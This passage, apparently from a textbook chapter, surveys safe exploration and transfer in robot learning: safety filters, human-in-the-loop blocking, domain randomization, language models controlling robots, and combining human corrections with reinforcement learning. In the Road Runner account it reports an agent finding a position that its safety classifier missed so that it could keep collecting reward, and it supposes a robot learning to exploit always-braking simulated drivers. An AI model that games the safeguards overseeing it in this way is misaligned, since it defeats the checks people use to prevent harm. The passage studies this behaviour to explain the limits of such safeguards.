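A more cautious agent starts with behavior that people know to be safe and expands from there. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used one such method, SafeOpt, to tune the settings of a four-rotor drone's controller. Bad settings could make the drone unstable.

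SafeOpt fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts how well each setting will work and how uncertain that prediction is. A setting counts as safe if its predicted performance, minus two standard deviations, is above a chosen minimum. The algorithm tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might reveal more safe ones. Each flight improves the model, and the set of safe settings usually grows. In the experiments, SafeOpt found good settings for the drone without a failure.

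The method must begin with at least one safe setting, and it requires a limit on how abruptly performance can change from one setting to the next. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that the second requirement is a serious weakness. The theory calls for a bound on the complexity of the unknown function, which engineers currently can't derive from what they know about a machine. Most implementations use a rule of thumb instead, such as the two standard deviations in the drone experiments, and lose the safety guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues show in numerical experiments that this can lead to unsafe trials. But with a very cautious bound, the algorithm may get stuck and stop exploring, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

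Fiedler and colleagues propose relying only on the largest measurement error and the fastest rate at which performance can change, both of which engineers can often estimate. Suppose a setting's measured score is 10, the measurement can be off by 1, and the minimum safe score is 5. If the score can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance between settings, every setting within 2 units is safe, because 10 − 1 − 2 × 2 = 5. But if the score can really change by 4 per unit, a setting 2 units away might score only 1, so the method's safety depends on getting this rate right.

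SafeOpt works for a handful of settings, but a neural network policy has far too many to search this way. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a complete policy that is safe but cautious, trained in simulation or on existing data. Its method, SOOPER, lets a bolder policy control the machine while adding up the safety penalties so far and a pessimistic estimate of those still to come. Suppose the penalty limit is 10, the agent has already accumulated 4, and the estimate for taking the next action and then following the cautious policy is 7. The total would be 11, so the cautious policy takes over at once.

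The bolder policy trains inside a learned model of the world, where each run ends when the cautious policy would have to take over. This encourages it to find routes that earn more reward without triggering a takeover. The researchers tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tires to reach a goal, making 60 control decisions a second. In five repetitions, the car's final policy earned about twice the reward of its starting policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

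That is unusually good evidence of safe learning on real hardware. The guarantee still concerns expected total cost, and it holds only if the car's true behavior falls within the model's range of plausible behavior. The experiments also started each run afresh, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning in a single run without resets for future work.

### A speed limit that fails on ice

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would be unsafe, so the policy can explore freely. Shields and control barrier functions, both covered in the safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), work this way.

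Suppose a delivery robot can brake at *b* = 2 m/s² and an obstacle is *d* = 1 m away. The robot can stop in time if its speed is at most √(2*bd*), which is √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 m/s. The filter allows any speed up to that limit and brakes if the policy outputs a higher one.

A *control barrier function* makes the braking gradual. Its value stays at or above zero while the robot is safe. One example is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the speed and *b* is the maximum braking rate, here 2 m/s². The filter lets this margin shrink only in proportion to its size, for example by no more than its own value per second. At 2 m/s, a robot 3 m from the obstacle has a margin of 2 m and may hold its speed. At 1.5 m away, the margin is 0.5 m and the robot has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. At 1 m away, the margin is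 zero and the robot has to brake at the full 2 m/s².

On ice, the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s². Stopping from 2 m/s takes 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 m, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s. The speed limit should have been 1 m/s. The filter applied its formula correctly, but used a braking rate that engineers had measured on familiar ground.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes a state that violates no constraint now from one from which the agent will also avoid violations later. When the robot on the ice is 1 m from the obstacle, it has not hit anything, but at that speed it can no longer brake in time.

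When the weather changes, the robot can brake briefly on an empty stretch of sidewalk and measure how fast it slows. This is better than assuming icy ground everywhere, which would halve the speed limit on dry days. The braking test is also a fairly safe form of exploration, but it doesn't help if the ice starts just beyond the test stretch. The filter also needs the right distance to obstacles, which it wouldn't have had for the glass bus shelter that a delivery robot hit after three of its sensors failed.

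### A person who blocks the worst actions

People can recognize many dangers that engineers can't write as a formula. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn and blocked every catastrophic action before it happened. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking for the rest of the training.

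The agents played three video games, which were slowed down at first so that a person could keep up. The researchers declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong or shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. All of them were easy to prevent at the last moment. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the classifier overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong classifier even stopped an agent that had earlier been rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

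In the third game, Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating that level than by moving on. An early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen and waited in the corner for the coyote, a position the classifier apparently didn't recognize as dangerous. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward, so it can also find gaps in a safeguard. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, 50 times lower than with no oversight but not zero.

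Penalties without blocking worked less well, and an agent that only lost points for catastrophes never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent played safely, it stopped getting examples of the danger, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action then varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A safeguard therefore has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

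The human time needed is the time per decision, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But a trained agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples from it would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of watching. It is therefore harder to build a classifier for a robot that already behaves well, because the person rarely sees the mistakes the classifier must learn to stop.

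The person blocking actions also needs enough time to react. Someone can stop a robot arm that moves slowly toward a vase, but the remote operators of driverless taxis would usually be too late to prevent a crash.

### Training on real robots

Robots can now learn some tasks on real hardware in less than an hour. *Physical AI* (2026), a different survey from the one of the same title above, describes a system called SERL that learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects in 25 to 50 minutes per task, with nearly perfect success. A four-legged robot using a method called DayDreamer learned to get up, stand and walk in one hour without resets. Both systems are a few years old. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which a robot learned to dribble a ball into a goal on a half-field 7 meters long.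 Each method tested started with 50 expert demonstrations and could take at most 7,000 actions. The best method scored within 10 minutes and another within 20, while a policy that only copied the demonstrations didn't score during its run.

These short times depend on controlled conditions. *Mulligan* (2026) points out that SERL and a similar system started each attempt from a narrow range of positions. SERL also had automatic rewards and a policy that reset the scene, and building these can take engineers much longer than the training.

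Often a person stands by as well. In HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL, the operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and takes over when the robot goes wrong. The 96-robot study used for comparison a single-robot reinforcement learning method in which an operator could also correct the robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* explains that this method left the original policy frozen and learned adjustments only to its movements, not to the gripper. Such limits make exploration safer but restrict what the robot can discover.

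Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, warn that fatigue and cost limit how long people can supervise training. Their system, AutoSERL, aims to provide corrections without a person. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second agent that decides when to interrupt the first, how to correct it and when to hand back control. A person can still step in, which makes sense because an automatic supervisor can also fail in unfamiliar situations.

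Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured how much time and human help a robot's unattended practice takes. Their inexpensive robot arm used one policy to put a cube in a tray and another to take it out again, so that each task reset the other. The policies didn't learn during the test, so the measurements reflect only the attempts themselves. In a ten-minute pilot session, the arm succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts, and a person had to help once. Failures took up 56 percent of the time a policy controlled the arm.

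A robot that calls for help every ten minutes would make 360 calls in 60 hours of practice. But a robot hand in earlier work by Gupta and colleagues trained for more than 60 hours without human resets, so the need for help depends heavily on how well the tasks undo each other. In Telrandhe and Sharma's later sessions, the arm succeeded in 79 percent of attempts under a simple rule of attempting whichever task was possible. Under a second rule, by which it called for help after two failures in a row, it succeeded in 66 percent and needed help twice as often per success. The sample was small, and most of the extra human time went to retrieving cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, rather than to calls triggered by the rule.

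The same experiment shows how easily practice leads a robot into unfamiliar situations. The policy that put the cube in the tray succeeded in all ten trials when a person set up the scene. In continuous practice, it at first failed all five attempts because each one began wherever the arm had last stopped. Returning the arm to its usual starting position fixed this, but the policy still succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts in the later sessions.

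Damage is harder to compare across studies. Telrandhe and Sharma record how far the joints travel as a rough measure of wear. They know of no earlier work that considers time, wear and human attention together when choosing what a robot should practice next.

### What the risk can buy

Trial and error can produce better behavior than copying, because the reward depends on the result and not on how closely the robot resembles its teacher. The race car doubled the reward of its starting policy, and the dribbling robot did something that a copy of the demonstrations couldn't. A robot can also find out what its own body can do. A person steering a two-armed robot may never think of bracing an object against the table, but the robot may find by chance that this works.

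A robot that learns by trial and error can also learn recoveries that nobody demonstrated. SERL's robots coped when something disturbed them during a task, and the four-legged robot learned to get back on its feet. Such robots make many mistakes, and if the mistakes are harmless, they provide the training data on recovery that demonstrations usually lack.

Trial and error suits tasks where a failed attempt does little damage, the robot can't reach people or valuable objects, and a person or machine can quickly reset the scene. An arm sorting soft toys inside a safety cage fits this description. A delivery robot could practice climbing curbs at walking speed in a fenced parking lot, or learn how its brakes behave on snow. It could repeat each attempt hundreds of times, with a soft barrier in place of a pedestrian.

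Crossing a road at a dark traffic light meets none of these conditions. An operator could approve each attempt and stop the robot if a car came too close, but even 300 successful crossings would be consistent with a failure rate of 1 percent, and they would reflect the performance of the robot and operator together. The robot would need to get most of its experience where a collision harms nobody, such as in a simulator.

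## What carries over from simulation and familiar places?

A robot can practice crossing a simulated road a million times without hurting anyone, but that practice helps on a real road only if the two roads are alike in the ways that affect what the robot should do. The same is true of practice in another city. The theory of Plaut and colleagues includes a condition of this kind, called local generalization, but engineers who move a robot to a new place usually have to test how much carries over.

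### Three ways to reuse a policy

The simplest way to transfer a policy is to run it unchanged, which researchers call *zero-shot transfer*. This works only if the same action is right for the same observation in both places and has a similar result. A delivery robot that learned to cross side streets in Los Angeles could probably cross them in Miami, because an eight-second gap in traffic gives it the same time to cross in both cities. It could fail in London, where the nearest cars come from the right instead of the left.

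Engineers can also *fine-tune* the network, which means training it further on a little data from the new setting. This allows the two settings to differ more, but most of what the network learned still has to be useful, and the new data have to cover what changed. The robot would need recordings of London traffic rather than of empty London sidewalks. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, a family of robot models from Google DeepMind, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours, though its robots are still clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

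An agent can adapt within seconds, without retraining, by inferring from its recent experience what kind of setting it is in. This works only if its training included similar settings and it experiences signs of the difference before the difference matters. A sidewalk robot can infer from a little wheel slip that the ground is icy, but it can't infer from its last ten seconds on the sidewalk whether drivers will stop at a traffic light that is out ahead.

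### How engineers train a robot in simulation

Most training in simulation follows roughly these steps:

1. Engineers build the simulator. They enter the robot's dimensions, weight and motor strength, add streets or objects, and use the laws of mechanics to compute how everything moves from one instant to the next.
2. They list the quantities that they can't measure exactly or that will change, and give each a range. For a delivery robot, these might include the friction of the ground, a load of 0 to 10 kilograms, light from dusk to midday glare, and a camera delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds.
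3. For each practice run, the simulator draws a value at random from every range. This is *domain randomization*.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the policy over all these runs.
5. On the real machine, the policy or a second network infers the actual values, or their combined effect, from how the robot responds to commands.

If ξ stands for one draw of all the values and *R*(π, ξ) for the reward that policy π earns with them, training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

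max over π of E[*R*(π, ξ)]

Developers hope that reality will resemble one more random draw. Training maximizes the average reward across draws, so a policy that fails completely in one draw out of 200 loses only about half a percent of the reward, and training does little to correct the failure.

Wide ranges also make a policy cautious. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RMA* that domain randomization trades some performance for robustness. A robot moving at 1.5 meters per second travels 7.5 centimeters during a 50-millisecond delay and 30 centimeters during a 200-millisecond delay. If it doesn't know its own delay, it always has to leave room for the longer distance. If it infers the real values, as in step 5, it no longer has to allow for conditions it isn't in.

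### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the control policies for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. An ordinary solving program worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy had to make the turns without dropping the cube.

The researchers used *automatic domain randomization*. Training began in a single simulated world, and the algorithm widened the range of a simulation setting whenever the policy did well at the edge of that range, so the difficulty rose with the policy's skill. Policies with a memory also showed signs of having learned to adapt to the particular hand and cube during an attempt.

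The real hand solved the cube 60 percent of the time when the solution took 15 turns, and 20 percent of the time for the hardest scrambles, which take 26. If every turn were equally difficult, 60 percent over 15 turns would mean a success rate of about 97 percent per turn. That is impressive for a policy trained without a real cube, but small differences from the simulator add up quickly over a long task.

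### Walking on ground that nobody simulated

Kumar and colleagues developed *rapid motor adaptation*, which takes less than a second, so that a robot could adapt before it fell over. An earlier method by Peng and colleagues needed four to eight minutes of new walking data in each setting, and a robot that can't yet walk there may damage itself while collecting the data.

Training for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms, had two phases. In the first, the simulator gave the robot 17 numbers it would never have outside the simulation, describing such things as the friction of the ground, the load on its back and the strength of its motors. One network compressed these into eight numbers, which the walking policy used to choose the robot's movements. The conditions changed at random during a run, about every 2.5 seconds on average.

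The second phase trained another network, the *adaptation module*, to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's last half second of movements and commands. It can do this because a leg that slips or carries extra weight doesn't move exactly as commanded. The correct numbers were available from the simulator, so ordinary supervised training was enough. The researchers let the robot walk using the module's poor early estimates and labeled the resulting stumbles with the correct numbers, much as DAgger labels a learner's mistakes.

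The module doesn't have to identify the cause of a problem. For example, it doesn't need to distinguish a heavier load from a weaker motor if both call for the same change in gait. On the real A1, the module updated its estimate 10 times a second, and the walking policy chose movements 100 times a second. The module uses half a second of history, during which the robot covers about 18 centimeters at 0.35 meters per second, the top speed that the training rewarded.

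The robot didn't fail once on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass or a dirt pile. It succeeded in 70 percent of trials going down steps on a trail and in 80 percent when crossing a pile of cement or pebbles. The simulator had no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. These surfaces presumably push, trip and slow the legs in some of the same ways as the rough and slippery ground used in training, so the robot's adjustments still worked. Failing on three descents out of ten is acceptable for a small research robot, but it would be unacceptable for a robot that uses steps near children.

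Newer systems use simulation for decisions as well as movements. The 2026 policy for alerting an exploring robot's operator and SafeMimic's 2025 risk estimates both came from simulation and helped real robots. Both transferred a judgment about whether something was going wrong, which may depend less on exact physics than turning a cube does.

### Where simulators differ from reality

Kumar and colleagues name three sources of the *simulation gap*: the simulated robot differs from the real one, real ground varies more than simulated ground, and simulators reproduce some kinds of physics poorly.

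Contact is one of these. A simulator can compute the path of a rigid leg through the air quite accurately. But when the foot lands, the force on it jumps almost instantly from zero to a large part of the robot's weight, and a small bump or a wet leaf can determine whether it slips. A slight error in the simulated surface can therefore produce a completely different next step.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but describing a towel as a grid of 50 by 50 points takes 7,500. How the towel folds also depends on friction between its layers.

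Sensors fail in ways that a clean simulation leaves out. *RoboColiseum*, a simulated test of robot control, added image noise and partly blocked the camera lens. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (in Chinese), this lowered the scores of all four general-purpose models tested, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell nearly four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's. Engineers can add such noise to training, but faults that share a cause are easier to overlook. If each of three simulated sensors fails independently in one run out of 1,000, all three fail together in one run out of a billion, so the robot would almost certainly never practice handling it. Three sensors failed at once on the delivery robot that crashed into a glass bus shelter.

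People may be the hardest part to simulate. Some simulators replay recorded traffic, but a recorded driver won't brake for a robot that wasn't there during the recording. Others give simulated drivers fixed rules. If those drivers always brake, a robot trained by reinforcement learning may learn to roll into the road to create a gap quickly, just as the Road Runner agent found a position that its safety classifier missed. That policy would do very well in simulation but could fail when a real driver is looking at a phone. Real drivers also change their behavior as they get used to robots, so an accurate simulator may become outdated.

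### Randomization covers only what someone chose to vary

Engineers might vary the height, brightness and color of simulated traffic lights, and the rain in front of them. A robot could then practice at a billion crossings and never reach one where the light was out, because none of these settings turns it off. Automatic domain randomization has the same limit, because it widens the range of each setting by itself, but people still choose which settings to include.

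Kumar and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the situations in training should encompass whatever the robot will meet. Their robot's success in tall grass shows that training needn't include every object, as long as a new object affects the robot through a property that varied in training. Training across a range of friction values prepares a robot for an oil spill that nobody thought of, but not for a missing manhole cover, because that hazard doesn't depend on friction.

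Features that stay constant in a simulator can also cause goal misgeneralization, as the coin's fixed position did in CoinRun. If simulated pedestrians cross only when it is safe, a delivery robot might learn to follow pedestrians instead of watching the traffic.

Engineers can look for such gaps by comparing the simulator with records of real trips. When a robot stops, asks for help or fails, they check whether any simulated run contained something similar. This finds only gaps that a robot has already encountered, but the other robots can then practice for them.

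### When old habits make a new task harder

*Negative transfer* occurs when earlier training leaves an agent worse at a new task than it would have been without that training. To detect it, engineers have to train two agents on the same amount of data from the new task, one with the earlier training and one without, and compare the results. Poor performance in a new place isn't enough to show negative transfer, because a robot trained on the streets of Los Angeles may do badly in London and still do better than one with no earlier street training.

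The Open X-Embodiment project, which pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robots in 2023, found a case where pooling lowered performance. A network trained only on one robot's own recordings succeeded in 92 percent of that robot's tasks, while the same kind of network trained on the pooled recordings succeeded in 73 percent. A far larger network trained on pooled recordings reached 91 percent, which suggests that the smaller one lacked the capacity to learn to control so many bodies at once. Pooling generally helped robots that had few recordings of their own.

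The harm is easy to miss in a small test. With 20 trials of each network, success rates of 92 and 73 percent would be about 18 and 15 successes, a difference that could well be due to chance. An engineer who has paid for a large pretrained model also has little reason to train a second one from scratch to check whether pretraining helped.

More data from the new task usually weakens old habits, but a robot has to make some mistakes or receive corrections to get that data. In London, a robot used to traffic on the right would at first check the wrong side of the road. Giving it an explicit rule about which side cars drive on is safer than waiting for its policy to adapt.

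### Simulating events too rare to record

Simulators are most attractive for events that a fleet rarely records and nobody could stage safely. Engineers used to build these scenes by hand, but a world model trained on large amounts of video can now generate them.

Waymo (2026) introduced such a model in February, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The model has generated scenes of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant on the road, a driver going the wrong way, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Waymo's cars have recorded few such events, if any, in nearly 200 million driverless miles. The model can generate them because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of other videos.

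Engineers can control a scene by describing a change in words, such as night or snow, by placing other road users and setting the traffic signals, or by changing what the Waymo car does. With the last option, they can take a real trip on which the car yielded and test whether it could safely have gone ahead. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded at the same spot. Long scenes are harder to generate because quality tends to drop, so Waymo made a more efficient version of the model for them.

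This is good evidence that Waymo can generate rare scenes that look realistic, but not that training on them reduces accidents. A generated elephant may have the right skin and shadow but move in a way no real elephant would. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the generated worlds for training, and the company also describes them as a stricter safety test. Neither use by itself shows how much the scenes help on real roads.

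A direct test would train two versions of the driving software, one with the generated scenes and one without, and run both on recordings of real rare events that neither had trained on. Waymo's announcement includes no such comparison. Gathering enough results from the road would take a long time. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars would meet an event that happens once in ten million miles about ten times a year. Even if they handled all ten well, their true failure rate for that event might still be as high as about one in four, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

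Some failures also come from outside the simulated scene. Waymo's engineers can set traffic signals in the model, so they can presumably simulate one that has lost power. But in the San Francisco blackout, the trouble came from the line of cars waiting for human agents, which even a perfect simulation of one car's surroundings wouldn't have revealed. Engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet and its staff, which doesn't require realistic images.

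### Language models at the controls

A general-purpose language model used in a robot has learned from text, images and code, including descriptions of many household tasks, but it may have had little or no practice with the robot's body.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) measured how much of this carries over. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes in different scenes, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. It could keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. The test therefore put a familiar task in an unfamiliar scene. The model could adjust using a little new data, but its network's parameters never changed.

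The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied widely by task. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part on a cart and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 episodes of the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. The models could already read music and do sums, so the piano and abacus tasks required little new beyond pressing a key or moving a bead, but handling cloth takes practice that they can't get from text.

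What carries over also depends on how engineers connect the model to the robot. In tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. The controller then supplies the physical skill, and the language model uses its general knowledge to decide what to do.

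The RoboColiseum results fit this division. The general-purpose models beat specialized robot policies at following instructions and judging space, but a specialized policy beat all four at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a pot but gripped it badly until the researchers told it to hold the handles. Recent experience also mattered. GPT-6 Astra put blocks in a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without that record. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

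These abilities are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot policies, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Playground, which sells evaluations of such models, notes that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and the robots are slow.

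Slow responses limit where these agents can be used. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the long delay between commands to the models' slow thinking and to internet speeds. In one set of RoboColiseum tests, a task took 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions on average, or nearly two minutes per decision. That delay is tolerable for clearing a table but not for crossing a street, where a gap in traffic would close before the robot moved.

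### Car parts in a Mercedes factory

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model of the same name on November 10. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the model moved the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids while a second model kept track of the workflow. The robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers. They succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

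The factory was much more familiar to this model than the simulated homes were to the language models. Apptronik, which makes the robot, said in June that Apollo 2 robots were already collecting training data at customers' sites, and its *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026) names Mercedes-Benz as one of those customers. According to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026, in Chinese), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved the model a great deal and that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. The 96 percent success rate therefore measures transfer to a real line after targeted preparation. The companies haven't disclosed the number of trials, so we can't tell how precise that figure is.

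Simulation contributed too. DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon model as a simulation engine that sped up the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Gasgoo reports that Argon turns real scenes into simulated training data and analyzes failed attempts. Because Gemini Robotics 2.5 also learned from so much real data, the 96 percent doesn't show how much of its skill came from simulation.

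Progress on other tasks was uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) (in Chinese) reports that, compared with its predecessor, the model raised the success rate from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, and from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table. For sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, the rate rose from 0 to only 52 percent. If a robot misses the dustpan or drops a bracket, it can usually try again, and engineers can collect hundreds of such failures in a day to train the next version.

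## Do combinations work better, and does the lesson last?

Developers of working robots rarely rely on one way of learning. Demonstrations give a robot a policy that works some of the time, a person corrects it where it fails, and trial and error can then make it faster and more reliable. It is harder to tell whether the robot will still act correctly months later, after several updates and in a slightly different situation.

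### The usual sequence

Teams vary the details, but the work on a real robot usually goes like this:

1. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations, simulated practice or both.
2. The robot starts work, and a person can take over when it goes wrong.
3. The system stores each takeover, including the seconds before it.
4. Engineers add these recordings to the earlier data and retrain the policy.
5. Reinforcement learning improves the policy further, using the robot's own successes and failures. The robot then returns to work, and the cycle repeats.

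Reinforcement learning comes late in training because the algorithm learns little until the robot sometimes succeeds. If random movements complete a task once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and the algorithm will have no successful behavior to reinforce. If a policy copied from people succeeds in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the algorithm has plenty of successes and failures to learn from.

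Like DAgger's labels, takeovers show how to recover from the robot's own mistakes. If a delivery robot drifts toward the curb for three seconds before the operator steers it back, a policy trained to copy the whole recording would also learn to drift. Engineers therefore use only the operator's steering for imitation. Reinforcement learning can also use the drift, as an example of what to avoid.

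Corrections can also have little effect on training when routine data far outnumbers them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm by sampling steps from human takeovers as often as all other recorded steps combined, which gave the corrections more weight. If takeovers make up 2 percent of the recorded steps, each takeover step counts 49 times as much as an ordinary one.

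### Who decides when a person takes over

In HG-DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training self-driving cars, the human expert decides when to take over. The original DAgger asks an expert to label actions while the learner is driving, or switches control between them at random. Both are awkward for people, who steer partly by feeling how the car responds. HG-DAgger gives the expert full control until they hand it back, and it collects new labels only during that time.

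The drawback is that someone has to watch the robot constantly. Suppose an operator has to take over ten times in an eight-hour shift, for 30 seconds each time. The operator spends 5 minutes correcting the robot and 475 minutes waiting for it to fail, and people get worse at this kind of monitoring over time.

In ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to ask a person for help. It asks when a situation is novel, which it measures by how much several networks disagree about what to do, or risky, meaning that it has a low estimated chance of completing the task from its current state. Engineers choose what share of the robot's time a person can supervise, and the algorithm sets its thresholds from recent scores to stay near that share.

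The researchers tested this on ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With this method, the robots performed 80 percent better and the participants did 58 percent better at the game than with the next best method. The study was small, but it measured how supervising the robots affected the person's performance on another task, which many robot experiments leave out.

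If the robot in the example above called for its ten takeovers itself and also raised 60 false alarms of 10 seconds each, the operator would be busy for 15 minutes per shift. One person could then serve up to 32 such robots, or fewer in practice because requests bunch together. But a robot that doesn't recognize a danger won't call anyone, as the CoinRun agent showed when it ran past the coin. A person watching can catch that mistake. It makes sense to have a person watch a new robot closely, and to let the robot decide when to ask for help only after its alarms have reliably flagged the mistakes that the person caught. Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering also leaves this decision to the robot, which asks for corrections only when none of its proposed movements seems right.

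### What corrections add and what trial and error adds

Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested how much reinforcement learning adds to imitation. They trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. The combined method used both imitation of those drivers and practice in simulation, with simple penalties for collisions and leaving the road. They grouped the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38 percent less often than imitation alone.

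Nobody took over from the policy in this experiment, so the gain came from adding trial and error. The gain also came entirely from simulation, where the car could crash as often as needed.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on real robot arms with HIL-SERL, a training method in which people give demonstrations and step in when the robot goes wrong. The tasks included inserting a memory module into a circuit board, fitting a timing belt and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. Training took about 1 to 2.5 hours per task. They also trained imitation policies on most of the tasks using HG-DAgger, with a similar amount of human help. HIL-SERL succeeded nearly every time. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation policies and finished 1.8 times as fast.

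Both methods received demonstrations and corrections, so those alone can't explain the difference. Training a policy only to imitate does little to make it faster than its teacher, whereas trial and error favors speed because finishing quickly earns the reward sooner. Without any demonstrations or corrections, the robots failed to learn the tasks researchers used for this check. They also did much worse when given ten times as many demonstrations but no corrections. With both kinds of human help, trial and error brought the policy close to perfect on these tasks.

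Physical Intelligence applied the combination to a much larger model in *π∗0.6* (2025). Its method, Recap, trains a value function to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Recap then labels each short sequence of movements by its *advantage*, or how much better it went than predicted. For example, if the value function predicts 100 more steps and then, ten steps later, predicts 70 instead of the expected 90, the robot is 20 steps ahead and the movements get a positive label. If it predicts 110, the label is negative. Human corrections always get a positive label.

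The model trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When deployed, it receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that went better than expected. This avoids the difficulty of applying standard reinforcement learning to very large models that generate movements by refining random noise.

On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The espresso and box-folding robots learned from both corrections and their own attempts, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The experiments on folding T-shirts and shorts isolate the effect of the robots' own attempts, because the robots learned from nothing else during practice. In one of these tests, which counted a shirt as folded only if the collar faced up, the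 robot succeeded 97 percent of the time after two rounds of practice with no new demonstrations or corrections. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

Experiments in 2026 extended this approach to fleets of robots. Wang and colleagues combined corrections with autonomous attempts, so their results also reflect both methods. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots got better at packaging phones by learning from other robots' successes instead of a person's corrections.

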